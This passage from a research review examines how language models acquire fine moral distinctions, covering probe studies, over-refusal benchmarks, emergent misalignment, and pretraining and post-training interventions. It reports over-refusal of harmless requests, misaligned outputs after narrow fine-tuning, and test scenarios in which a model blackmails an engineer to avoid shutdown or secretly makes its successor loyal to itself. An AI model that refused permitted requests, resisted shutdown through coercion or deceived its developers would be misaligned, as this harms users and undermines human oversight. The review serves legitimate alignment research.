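The models also captured differences within each category only weakly. People consider a killing a clearer case of harm than a slap, and Li and colleagues tested whether clearer cases lay closer to the average for their category. Even at the best layer, the correlation averaged 0.37 across models and categories, and it never exceeded 0.55. Each judgment came from a single person, so noisy labels are probably part of the reason the correlations were low.

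In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found a more general verdict direction in three post-trained models. Shi asked the models whether an action was acceptable, mentioning either a social rule or the action's effects on people. The verdict direction tracked whether the action was acceptable, and a second direction tracked which kind of reason the question mentioned. Scores on the two were almost uncorrelated. The kind of moral reason therefore seems to cut across the verdict, as in the cross-cutting arrangement of kindness and fairness, rather than being a subcategory of it.

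However, the training questions contained equal numbers of every combination of verdict and reason, which favors uncorrelated directions. The probe for the kind of question was also right on only 19 of 32 newly written questions. Guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five.

### Moral dilemmas

Dilemmas are a natural place to look for combinations of simpler moral distinctions. Reblitz-Richardson used Claude to generate 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. For every pair, a probe learned to tell the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences.

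The directions for two foundations, such as care and authority, define a plane. The squared length of a dilemma direction's projection onto that plane gives the share of the direction that the two foundations explain. At the best layer for each pair, this share averaged about 12%, 2.7 times the 4.4% average for pairs unrelated to the dilemma. Picking the best layer exaggerates the result slightly, since the averages over all layers were 9.1% and 3.9%. The two foundations contributed about equally in most cases, and the pattern was similar in OLMo-2 7B.

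Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself. It could also come from a difference in format, because the dilemmas are short narratives, while the sentences for single foundations are plain statements. Wording can matter a lot. In the comparison with the psychologists' vignettes, two directions for the same foundation explained only about 0.5% to 4% of each other, even without a dilemma. A fairer test would compare the dilemmas with equally long narratives that raise just one moral concern.

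None of this shows when models learn to represent dilemmas, because Reblitz-Richardson trained these probes only on finished models. A model could have learned the directions for care and authority first and combined them later, or it could have learned both together with the dilemma direction from the same stories. Running the 15 probes on early checkpoints would be quick, but each probe has only about four test examples, far too few to tell when a model first represents a dilemma.

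## What goes wrong when a model has the broad distinctions but not the fine ones?

In the four-act example, the network took only about one and a half times as long to learn the fine distinctions as the broad ones. The gap was small because each time the network saw an act, it saw all of the act's features. Real text is less complete. For example, a sentence about cheating usually makes clear that people disapprove, but often leaves out which rule the cheat broke.

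Suppose that people still praise or blame the four acts every time, but each act's own feature appears in only a tenth of experiences. The 1 for "cheating breaks a rule" then becomes 0.1, as do the entries for the other three features. The singular value of the fine modes drops from 1 to 0.1. The broad modes lose much less, going from 1.73 to √2.01, or about 1.42, because most of their strength comes from the praise and blame. With ε = 0.01 as before, the formula of Saxe and colleagues gives

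broad modes: (τ/1.42) ln(1.42/0.01) ≈ 3.5τ

fine modes: (τ/0.1) ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 23τ

The fine modes previously took 4.6τ. The next table shows the network's state if training stops at various points. The correct predictions are now 0.1 for cheating and 0 for hitting.

| Training stops at | Fine modes learned | Prediction that cheating breaks a rule | Prediction that hitting breaks a rule | Cosine between hitting and cheating |
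|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5τ | 18% | 0.059 | 0.041 | 0.97 |
| 10τ | 45% | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.94 |
| 23τ | 92% | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| Never | 100% | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.87 |

The last column compares the network's internal representations of the two acts. In this example, it also shows how strongly the network would extend a new fact about hitting to cheating. Between 3.5τ and 23τ, the network has learned that people blame both acts, but it represents them as nearly the same thing. By 3.5τ, it has already eliminated more than 99% of the squared error it can ever eliminate, so a developer watching the average error would see almost no sign of this problem and little reason to continue training.

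Rarity also has a lasting effect. The cosine ended at 0.27 when the features appeared every time, but it ends at 0.87 when they are rare, however long training goes on.

The delay in a language model is probably shorter than 23τ. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that plain gradient descent improves slowly on infrequent words, while the optimizer Adam is less sensitive to how rare a word is. The same imbalance slows the learning of rare moral features, although these are not the same as rare words.

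### Too few examples, too little training or too small a model

A model could be "undertrained on nuance" in several ways. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a simple way to separate them. It treats a model's abilities as a long list of discrete skills, learned in order of how often the text requires them. Three things can stop the model from learning skills further down the list.

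- **Size.** If each skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C skills.
- **Examples.** If a fraction *p* of D training examples calls for a skill, the model sees about D × p of them, and it needs some minimum number.
- **Training time.** If the model reads each text only once, the number of steps it needs for a skill is proportional to 1/p.

For instance, if one passage in ten million depends on a particular moral distinction and a model needs a thousand such passages to learn it, the model has to read ten billion passages, however large it is. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on this scheme, assumes that rereading the same text creates no new rare skills.

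Michaud and his co-authors tested the scheme on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. A small network learned each task fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency. Larger networks learned rarer tasks, as did networks trained on more data. The pattern was less clear in real language, where the Pythia models' predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of one. This suggests that predicting most tokens draws on several skills, as judging a lie told to protect someone presumably does.

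### Lacking a distinction or ignoring it

A model may treat a protective lie like a humiliating one because it lacks the distinction, because it has learned the distinction but doesn't use it, or because its training rewarded the same response to both. Different evidence supports each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the distinction | Good probes fail on new wording, and the model still fails when someone asks the question differently |
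| The model learned it but does not use it | Probes or other questions reveal the distinction in cases where the behavior ignores it |
| Training rewarded the broad response | The behavior appears with a particular stage of training and changes when the examples or rewards change |

Only the explanation that the model never learned the distinction fits the calculation above. The other two explanations can be true at the same time, since a model may ignore a distinction because using it never earned a reward.

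### Refusing harmless requests

Assistants trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones that look similar. This is called exaggerated refusal or over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

The classic test is XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything. OR-Bench, from 2024, expanded the idea to about 80,000 automatically written prompts. XSTest is still in use. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), for example, uses it and scores refusal and harm separately, because a response that doesn't refuse has not necessarily complied.

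*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a model that still refused 59% of XSTest's safe but alarming prompts, compared with only 8% of ordinary harmless ones. A probe for harmfulness gave the safe but alarming prompts an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts. So the model's hidden states distinguished these safe prompts from harmful ones quite well, even though its behavior often did not.

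The model seems to have learned this distinction but not to use it. However, the average could hide a difference between the prompts it refused and those it answered. If the refused prompts had higher harm scores, the model was partly misjudging them. Comparing the two groups within XSTest would help settle this.

Evidence also suggests that safety training teaches the broad response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that models without such training may answer harmful requests but do not reject the harmless look-alikes, and that strengthening the training raises refusals of both. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes a mechanism. Its method removes the words that express harmful intent from harmful requests in the training data, leaving the innocent phrasing that happened to accompany them. In the space of hidden states, harmless requests that the models refused lay closer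 to this leftover phrasing than those they answered did.

This is a correlation, but training could explain it. If the training examples reward refusing harmful requests and rarely penalize refusing harmless ones, a model loses little by reacting to the phrasing. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats this as a reward problem and penalizes refusals of harmless prompts.

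*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) distinguishes oversensitivity to single words such as "kill" from failure to take account of context, such as an explanation the user gave earlier in the conversation. It tests the first with 580 single prompts, 340 of them safe, and the second with conversations built around scenarios. Context errors are the better place to look for a missing fine distinction, because avoiding them requires the model to combine several pieces of information, while a refusal triggered by one word may only reflect a habit of refusing prompts that contain it.

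### Weighing conflicting considerations

If models lack moral nuance because they are too small, larger ones should do better on difficult cases. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) found that they do, but that improvement with size is slow. He tested 75 model configurations, ranging from 270 million to a trillion parameters, on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including people's ages, their number and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto measured how strongly each factor affected a model's choices and compared the results with 40 million human decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment.

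The distance from human preferences, D, fell with model size, S, as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by about 21%, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many. Size accounted for half of the variation between models.

However, this measure is a weak test of fine distinctions. It averages the effect of each factor over all the others, so a model could match people perfectly by adding up fixed weights for age, number and so on. That model would miss interactions between factors, as when lying counts against an act in one context but not in another. Matching people also does not guarantee good judgment, since one of the nine factors is social status.

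*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer to testing nuance, because it grades how a model reasons instead of which option it picks. In one of its 1,000 scenarios, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user wonders whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 per scenario. Some are for noticing a relevant consideration, and others are for explaining how considerations bear on one another. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3.

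Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases to check that the criteria measured the quality of an argument and not agreement with a verdict. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55, while deliberately weaker arguments scored differently from good ones.

Neither model size nor scores in mathematics, coding or science predicted the results. Within a model family, a mid-sized or even the smallest version often did best. This counts against the idea that moral nuance simply improves with size, but the scores may partly reflect how much a model writes down. The main results come from grading models' reasoning traces, which for closed models such as GPT-5 are generally summaries, so a model gets no credit for a consideration that its trace leaves out.

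*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found another sign of missing nuance. It classified models' explanations by stage of moral reasoning, much as Kohlberg classified people's. Model size made little difference, and each model had nearly the same profile across six quite different dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning depends more on the case.

It is hard to tell what causes these failures, because the tests look only at the answers of finished assistants. Takemoto found that models which reason at length before answering were closer to human preferences, and that the difference was largest for small models. This is only weak evidence that small models have learned more than their quick answers show, because the comparison was partly between different models, not the same model with and without reasoning. The uniform explanations might come from post-training that rewarded principled-sounding answers.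 Giving the same dilemmas to a model before and after post-training could test this.

### When narrow training makes a model broadly bad

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for computer code, followed by code with security flaws and no warning about them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and recommended crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

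*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When the user explained that the flawed code was for a security course, the same training had little effect on other topics, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as the code itself.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect resembles what the four-act network does halfway through training, when it applies a new fact about hitting to cheating as well. But GPT-4o was a finished model that could tell insecure code from praise of dictators, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain why it treated them alike.

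Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). A model can fit a set of bad medical advice by learning to give bad medical advice, or by learning to be bad in general. They found that the general solution is more efficient and more stable, so training tends to reach it first. In earlier work, they showed that training on different kinds of bad advice shifted models' hidden states in nearly the same direction.

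Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, which controls the size of the training steps. If training could easily find a narrow solution, some runs should have learned the risky financial advice as well as the others while behaving better elsewhere. On a set of 320 questions about harmful topics, no run scored more than about two points out of 100 above another unless it had also learned the advice less well. In most cases, models that learned the narrow data better also behaved worse in general.

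This preference for the general solution loosely resembles Saxe's result, since both favor a pattern that many cases share. However, Saxe's equations do not cover fine-tuning a finished model.

### How robust is the effect?

Researchers usually measure misalignment by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for agreement with human values but still makes sense. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules at the threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

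They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences produced 5.9% misaligned answers, and training on toilet humor and similar themes produced 4.5%. Low rates of misalignment may therefore show only that unusual training disturbs a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they trained on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some.

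The contrast between insecure and educational code does not always hold either. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and educational code to 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of the original result.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated between training a Qwen model on risky and on safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and further risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They also did not consistently find the sudden change in the model's weights that Turner's team had linked to the onset of misalignment. They used only one model and did reproduce the basic effect, so their results cast more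 doubt on claims about how suddenly it appears and how easily it goes away than on its existence.

The most systematic comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behavior, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

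where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate after it. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5, since the behavior has covered half the distance to 100%. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. It had no clear relationship with size. Part of the highest score may reflect lost ability, because Ministral also became worse at other tasks. The near-zero score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged.

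In these results, fine-tuning changed behavior beyond what the training data covered, but it did so unevenly, which undermines the idea that models simply become "bad". Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. For example, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions on average but did increase discrimination.

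### What happens to the fine distinction?

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that models can learn a narrower rule when the training examples require one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were safe. They then asked the model ordinary questions and versions of them that referred to the sea.

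| Topic of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Inviting historical figures to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The safe recipes showed the model where the bad behavior stopped, so it no longer misbehaved everywhere. In the original experiment, every example was bad, so nothing in the training data penalized the general solution. This supports the explanation that training rewarded a broad response, or at least didn't penalize it. The new rule was still not very fine, because the model also gave bad answers on topics other than fish dishes when the sea was merely mentioned.

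A model can also keep a distinction while acting against it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the training answers became more absurd, misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned more probability to the right ones.

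They also taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, one at a time. The more strongly a probe indicated that the model still represented the true version, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation of 0.96. Some training data had the model assert the falsehood, while other data described a world in which it was true. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the model came to represent the story as true. This is a clear case of training a model to ignore a distinction it has, although the distinction is between true and false rather than right and wrong, and there were only 12 events.

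Nadaf's work suggests that the broad response draws on something the model already has. He gave the Qwen model the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its hidden states differed. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the narrow lesson may have depended on the broad one.

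Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering single features could produce or largely remove misalignment. They traced these features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did, so a model can apparently learn about villains without learning to answer like one.

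Fine-tuning may also damage the finer distinctions themselves. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play 100 different characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code and for 73% afterward. It still followed instructions perfectly in a simple lookup task, so the change was not simply a loss of the ability to use the scale.

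But training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so more than half of the increase came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. The result was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where extreme answers rose from 30% to 60% after training on insecure code and fell slightly after training on secure code. The loss of nuance therefore extends beyond moral questions, and the model lost an ability it already had rather than failing to learn it.

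None of these experiments tests whether missing fine distinctions make a model generalize bad behavior too widely, because all of them start from finished models. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a series of pretraining checkpoints on the same narrow set of bad examples. If the calculation for the four acts is a good guide, the bad behavior should spread further when fine-tuning starts from an earlier checkpoint. Early checkpoints cannot answer questions properly, but Nadaf's main measure would still work, since it only compares the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten good and bad answers.

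## Can later training supply the fine distinctions?

In the four-act example, a network that starts on poor data can catch up. Suppose it trains until 3.5τ on examples that rarely show each act's own feature, and has learned only 18% of the fine modes. If every example shows the feature from then on, the fine modes' singular value rises from 0.1 to 1, and by Saxe's equation the network needs another 4.3τ to learn them. A network trained on the better examples from the start would need 4.6τ. The early training does no harm because the fine modes still link the same acts to the same features, only more strongly.

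Real data are rarely this tidy, and what a network learns early can sometimes interfere with what it learns later.

### Critical learning periods

In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life could permanently destroy its sight in that eye. Biologists use the term "critical learning period" for a time early in development when a temporary loss of input does lasting damage. They usually explain these periods by chemical changes that make it harder for an older brain to form new connections.

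Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but Alessandro Achille and colleagues found a similar effect in them. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), they trained networks on blurred images first and normal images later, and the early blur left a lasting deficit.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the cause in linear networks like Saxe's. They gave one network two parallel pathways from input to output, like two eyes, and stopped one pathway from learning for 150 passes through the data.

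| When the pathway stopped learning | Effect |
|---|---|
| Start of training | The other pathway learned every mode |
| Pass 400 | Only the modes that the network had not yet learned were affected |
| Pass 750 | Almost none, and the pathways shared every mode equally |

The modes still unlearned at pass 400 were the weakest. If fine moral distinctions are weak modes, they would remain vulnerable for longer than broad ones. However, the whole network ended up with the right answers in all three cases, and only the division of labor between the pathways changed. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) describes this as a winner-take-all effect of handicapping half of the network, which differs from a whole network losing its ability to learn.

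The other experiment by Kleinman and his co-authors is more relevant here, because the early training did change the answers. A network saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a 100-by-100 table and had to fill in the rest. It trained first on a table with ten modes and then on a different table with five. It filled in the second table well if the switch came early, before it had learned many modes of the first. If the switch came late, it filled in the gaps badly, because the leftover modes gave it other ways to fit the entries it could see.

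This damage disappeared when the network was given 3,000 or 4,000 entries, because fewer wrong solutions then fit the data. It also did not occur when the first table was simpler than the second, with two modes instead of ten.

Both conditions are encouraging for a model that has learned only broad moral distinctions, since its early knowledge is too simple rather than too complicated. But simple early knowledge can still hinder later learning. In another version, the network trained first on only 1,000 entries of a table and later on 1,250 or 1,500 entries of the same table. The longer it had trained on the partial data, the worse it did. Early gaps therefore matter most when the later data add little. That could be a problem for post-training, which uses far less text than pretraining.

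### When safety material enters pretraining

Nobody seems to have varied when a language model first sees fine moral distinctions. The closest experiments vary when it sees safety material, such as explanations of why something is harmful or examples of an assistant declining a dangerous request.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text. They had another language model rewrite harmful passages with more context. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also turned the most harmful passages into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request, and those dialogues into "moral education" articles, which briefly discuss the ethics involved.

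All the models then had the same safety training, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers trained them further on harmless mathematics problems, which weakened the effect of the safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
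| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

Maini and his co-authors credit moral education with the largest gain, but adding refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for moral education. The gains might change if the researchers added the material in a different order.

The second row is the most relevant to fine distinctions. Removing harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it was never trained on examples of what it was supposed to avoid. A model trained only on text about kind lies would likewise have little chance to learn how cruel lies differ.

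The team also tested whether safety material could wait until after pretraining. They inserted a special marker into harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict the marker when a text turned harmful. While the model wrote, a search procedure could then discard continuations likely to lead to the marker. After the mathematics training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the markers had been in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they had been only in fine-tuning. This suggests that starting early helps, but the markers may explain only part of the difference, because the 8% figure appears to come from a model that also had the rewritten passages, refusals and moral education in pretraining.

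*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) directly varied when safety material entered training. The models were the same size and trained on 600 billion tokens. Each began with safe text only, and the safety material entered after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. The safest starting point depended on the test and on whether the model wrote normally or with the search procedure.

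| Test | Safest start, normal writing | Safest start, with the search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against attack text optimized for each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and his co-authors suggest that when a model generates text in the ordinary way, safety material works better if it is introduced after the model has a general command of language, because a model that sees it too early may learn only shallow rules. The search relies on a close association between the marker and harmful text, so it may benefit from an early start, which gives that association more time to develop.

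A linear probe also separated safe from harmful text best in models trained on safety material from the start, especially when that material included the markers. But these models were often not the safest in normal writing.

The experiment did not isolate timing, because models that started later also saw less safety material. A model that started at 60% could see it only in the last 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make models safer, so quantity cannot explain everything. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, because a later start could be better in itself, or extra refusals could stop helping after a certain amount.

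Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found less reason to start early. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, then asked them which of two actions, one aligned and one misaligned, an AI assistant would take in each of thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own.

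An ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from its training data lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AIs behave well, about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. The rate also fell on questions for which the team had written no documents, from 40% to 6%.

Tice and colleagues then compared adding synthetic documents throughout training with adding them only in the last 1%. After identical post-training, the models chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time when documents were added throughout and 15.2% when they were added late. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic documents, so starting early helped very little. Before post-training, the late documents had made the larger difference. The researchers could do only one training run for each condition, so the two-point gap may be due to chance.

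All three studies measure safety behavior. None tests whether a model can distinguish a lie that protects someone from one that humiliates someone, which is a much finer distinction than refusing to help with malware requires. The studies do show that pretraining can affect behavior after post-training, and that material added very late can have most of the effect of material added throughout.

### Fables or bare statements?

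Reblitz-Richardson tested how the form of moral text matters by giving three copies of OLMo-2 1B the same amount of fine-tuning on different texts. The copies came from the checkpoint at step 1,000, when probes were only beginning to detect moral words. One copy was trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen, another on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on writing by Darwin, chosen because it was not about morality.

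| Fine-tuning text | Tokens in the text | Best probe accuracy | Critical noise, original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables | 247,000 | 0.740 | 7.38 |
| Bare statements | 500,000 | 0.750 | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 420,000 | 0.750 | 6.94 |

The probes were equally accurate, but it took less noise to disrupt them in the model trained on bare statements. That model had largely memorized its repetitive training sentences, and Reblitz-Richardson thinks this left it with narrow features that fail easily.

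The difference is smaller than it first appears. As in the comparison of layers, part of it comes from scale, because the typical numbers in that model's hidden states were about 10% smaller. A later analysis corrected for this and for the original test's coarsely spaced noise levels. The corrected gap between fables and statements was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval (0.01 to 0.91) that barely excludes zero.

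Training on Darwin's prose left the model about as robust as training on the fables did, so the result is not evidence that moral stories teach morality better than other text. It fits a simpler explanation: repeating one sentence pattern harms a model, while varied prose does not.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether later training can supply missing distinctions. The settings Reblitz-Richardson gives imply that each copy processed about two million tokens during fine-tuning, roughly a thousandth of what the model processes between neighboring checkpoints in pretraining. The probe tested moral words, not the harder pairs whose moral difference depends on context. None of the three texts raised the probe's accuracy, whereas ordinary pretraining raised it sharply over the next 3,000 steps.

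### What post-training changes

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that the five moral foundations were already distinct in the base models it examined, which suggests that post-training didn't teach the models these distinctions. Post-training did change how distinct the foundations were.

The changes went in different directions. In Llama-3.1 8B, care became much more distinct. Its score rose by 0.35, compared with a range of 0.16 to 0.71 across the base models' scores. In Mistral 7B, sanctity gained 0.25. In Qwen2.5 7B, all five foundations became less distinct, while Llama-3.1 70B hardly changed. These figures compare the same layer before and after post-training, so some apparent losses could be information that moved to another layer.

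Post-training also made the Llama models more consistent from layer to layer. In the 8B base model, the moral posts scored lower than the posts about social norms at 33% of layers, when they should have scored higher. After post-training, this happened at 4% of layers. Post-training also more than tripled the effect of steering along the moral directions on the 8B model's answers, but in the Qwen models it reduced that effect to between a quarter and a half of its earlier size.

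The paper concludes that post-training rewires moral structure but does not introduce it. That is a reasonable description of the five foundations, but pretraining had already supplied all five, so post-training had none left to introduce. Whether post-training can add finer distinctions is a separate question, and testing it would require first finding a distinction that the base model lacks.

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about teaching moral reasoning through fine-tuning. They argue that models improve on moral tasks much as they do on tasks about word meaning, by learning which expressions occur in similar contexts. But the moral point of a remark often depends on what the speaker implies. "You've done quite enough" could be thanks to a volunteer or a rebuke to someone who is meddling, and the reader can't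 tell which from the words alone. Liu and colleagues call this the pragmatic dilemma and consider it the main obstacle to moral reasoning that generalizes.

This resembles the gap between moral words and moral context in early pretraining. But the argument is about current training methods, and some of those methods now generalize better than one would expect from it.

### When alignment training carries over

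*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting a finished model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could advance a goal through misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

| Further training | Approximate size | Misaligned behavior |
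|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on examples of the right action alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Training on answers that explained the choice helped much more. Conversations in which the model advised a user who faced the dilemma were the most efficient training material, although they looked least like the test. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader audit of its behavior.

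Quality mattered as well as variety. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, misaligned behavior rose to 19%, almost as high as it was without the training.

These results are good evidence that later training can make a model apply moral considerations in new situations, but weaker evidence that it can teach new considerations. Claude Sonnet 4 itself helped to generate the advice, given instructions and parts of the constitution. It could evidently draw the relevant distinctions when guided, and the training taught it to do so without guidance. This seems to match one of the three explanations for missing nuance, that the model had the distinctions but did not use them.

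In a separate experiment, training on a large set of texts about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, and that such documents change those expectations. If so, early learning limits later behavior, but further training on documents can loosen that limit.

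However, alignment training often generalizes poorly, Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which describes the plans of an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better results for more limited problems. They had AI agents devise post-training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each of these failures already has public tests, which most fine moral distinctions lack. Generalizing from one test of deception to another is also a smaller step than generalizing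 from advice about dilemmas to conduct in them.

### Better order or more varied examples?

Developers could try to teach moral nuance by ordering the material from simple cases to hard ones, or by supplying more and better examples in any order. The four-act network gives some idea of what examples alone can do. In the earlier calculation, each act's own feature was rare. The next table extends that calculation to other frequencies.

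| How often the feature appears | Time to learn the fine modes | Final cosine between hitting and cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23τ | 0.87 |
| 20% | 15τ | 0.75 |
| 50% | 7.8τ | 0.50 |
| 100% | 4.6τ | 0.27 |

Rarity has a lasting effect on this network, but the order of training does not, because if training goes on long enough, the final representations depend only on the data the network ends up fitting. The network also learns the broad distinction first on its own, so a curriculum that begins with good and bad would mostly repeat what training does anyway.

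The best case for deliberate ordering comes from Sam's experiment, in which a 20% delay often worked better than an immediate start. Kleinman's tables show that early habits can persist when later data are scarce, so there is reason to put rare moral distinctions into pretraining instead of leaving them all to a small post-training set. Neither result supports a detailed moral curriculum. Sam's models trained first on safe text and then on a mixture of safety material, with no progression from simple moral cases to subtle ones.

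The evidence for varied examples is stronger, though most of it also concerns behavior. Training on advice about dilemmas worked better than training on many more examples that resembled the test, and documents added in the last 1% of pretraining did almost as well as documents added throughout. The examples also need to show where a rule stops applying. GPT-4o learned a narrower rule from poisoned fish recipes when the training data also included safe recipes. A model learning about lies would similarly need examples of both lies and truths, each told sometimes to protect people and sometimes to humiliate them.

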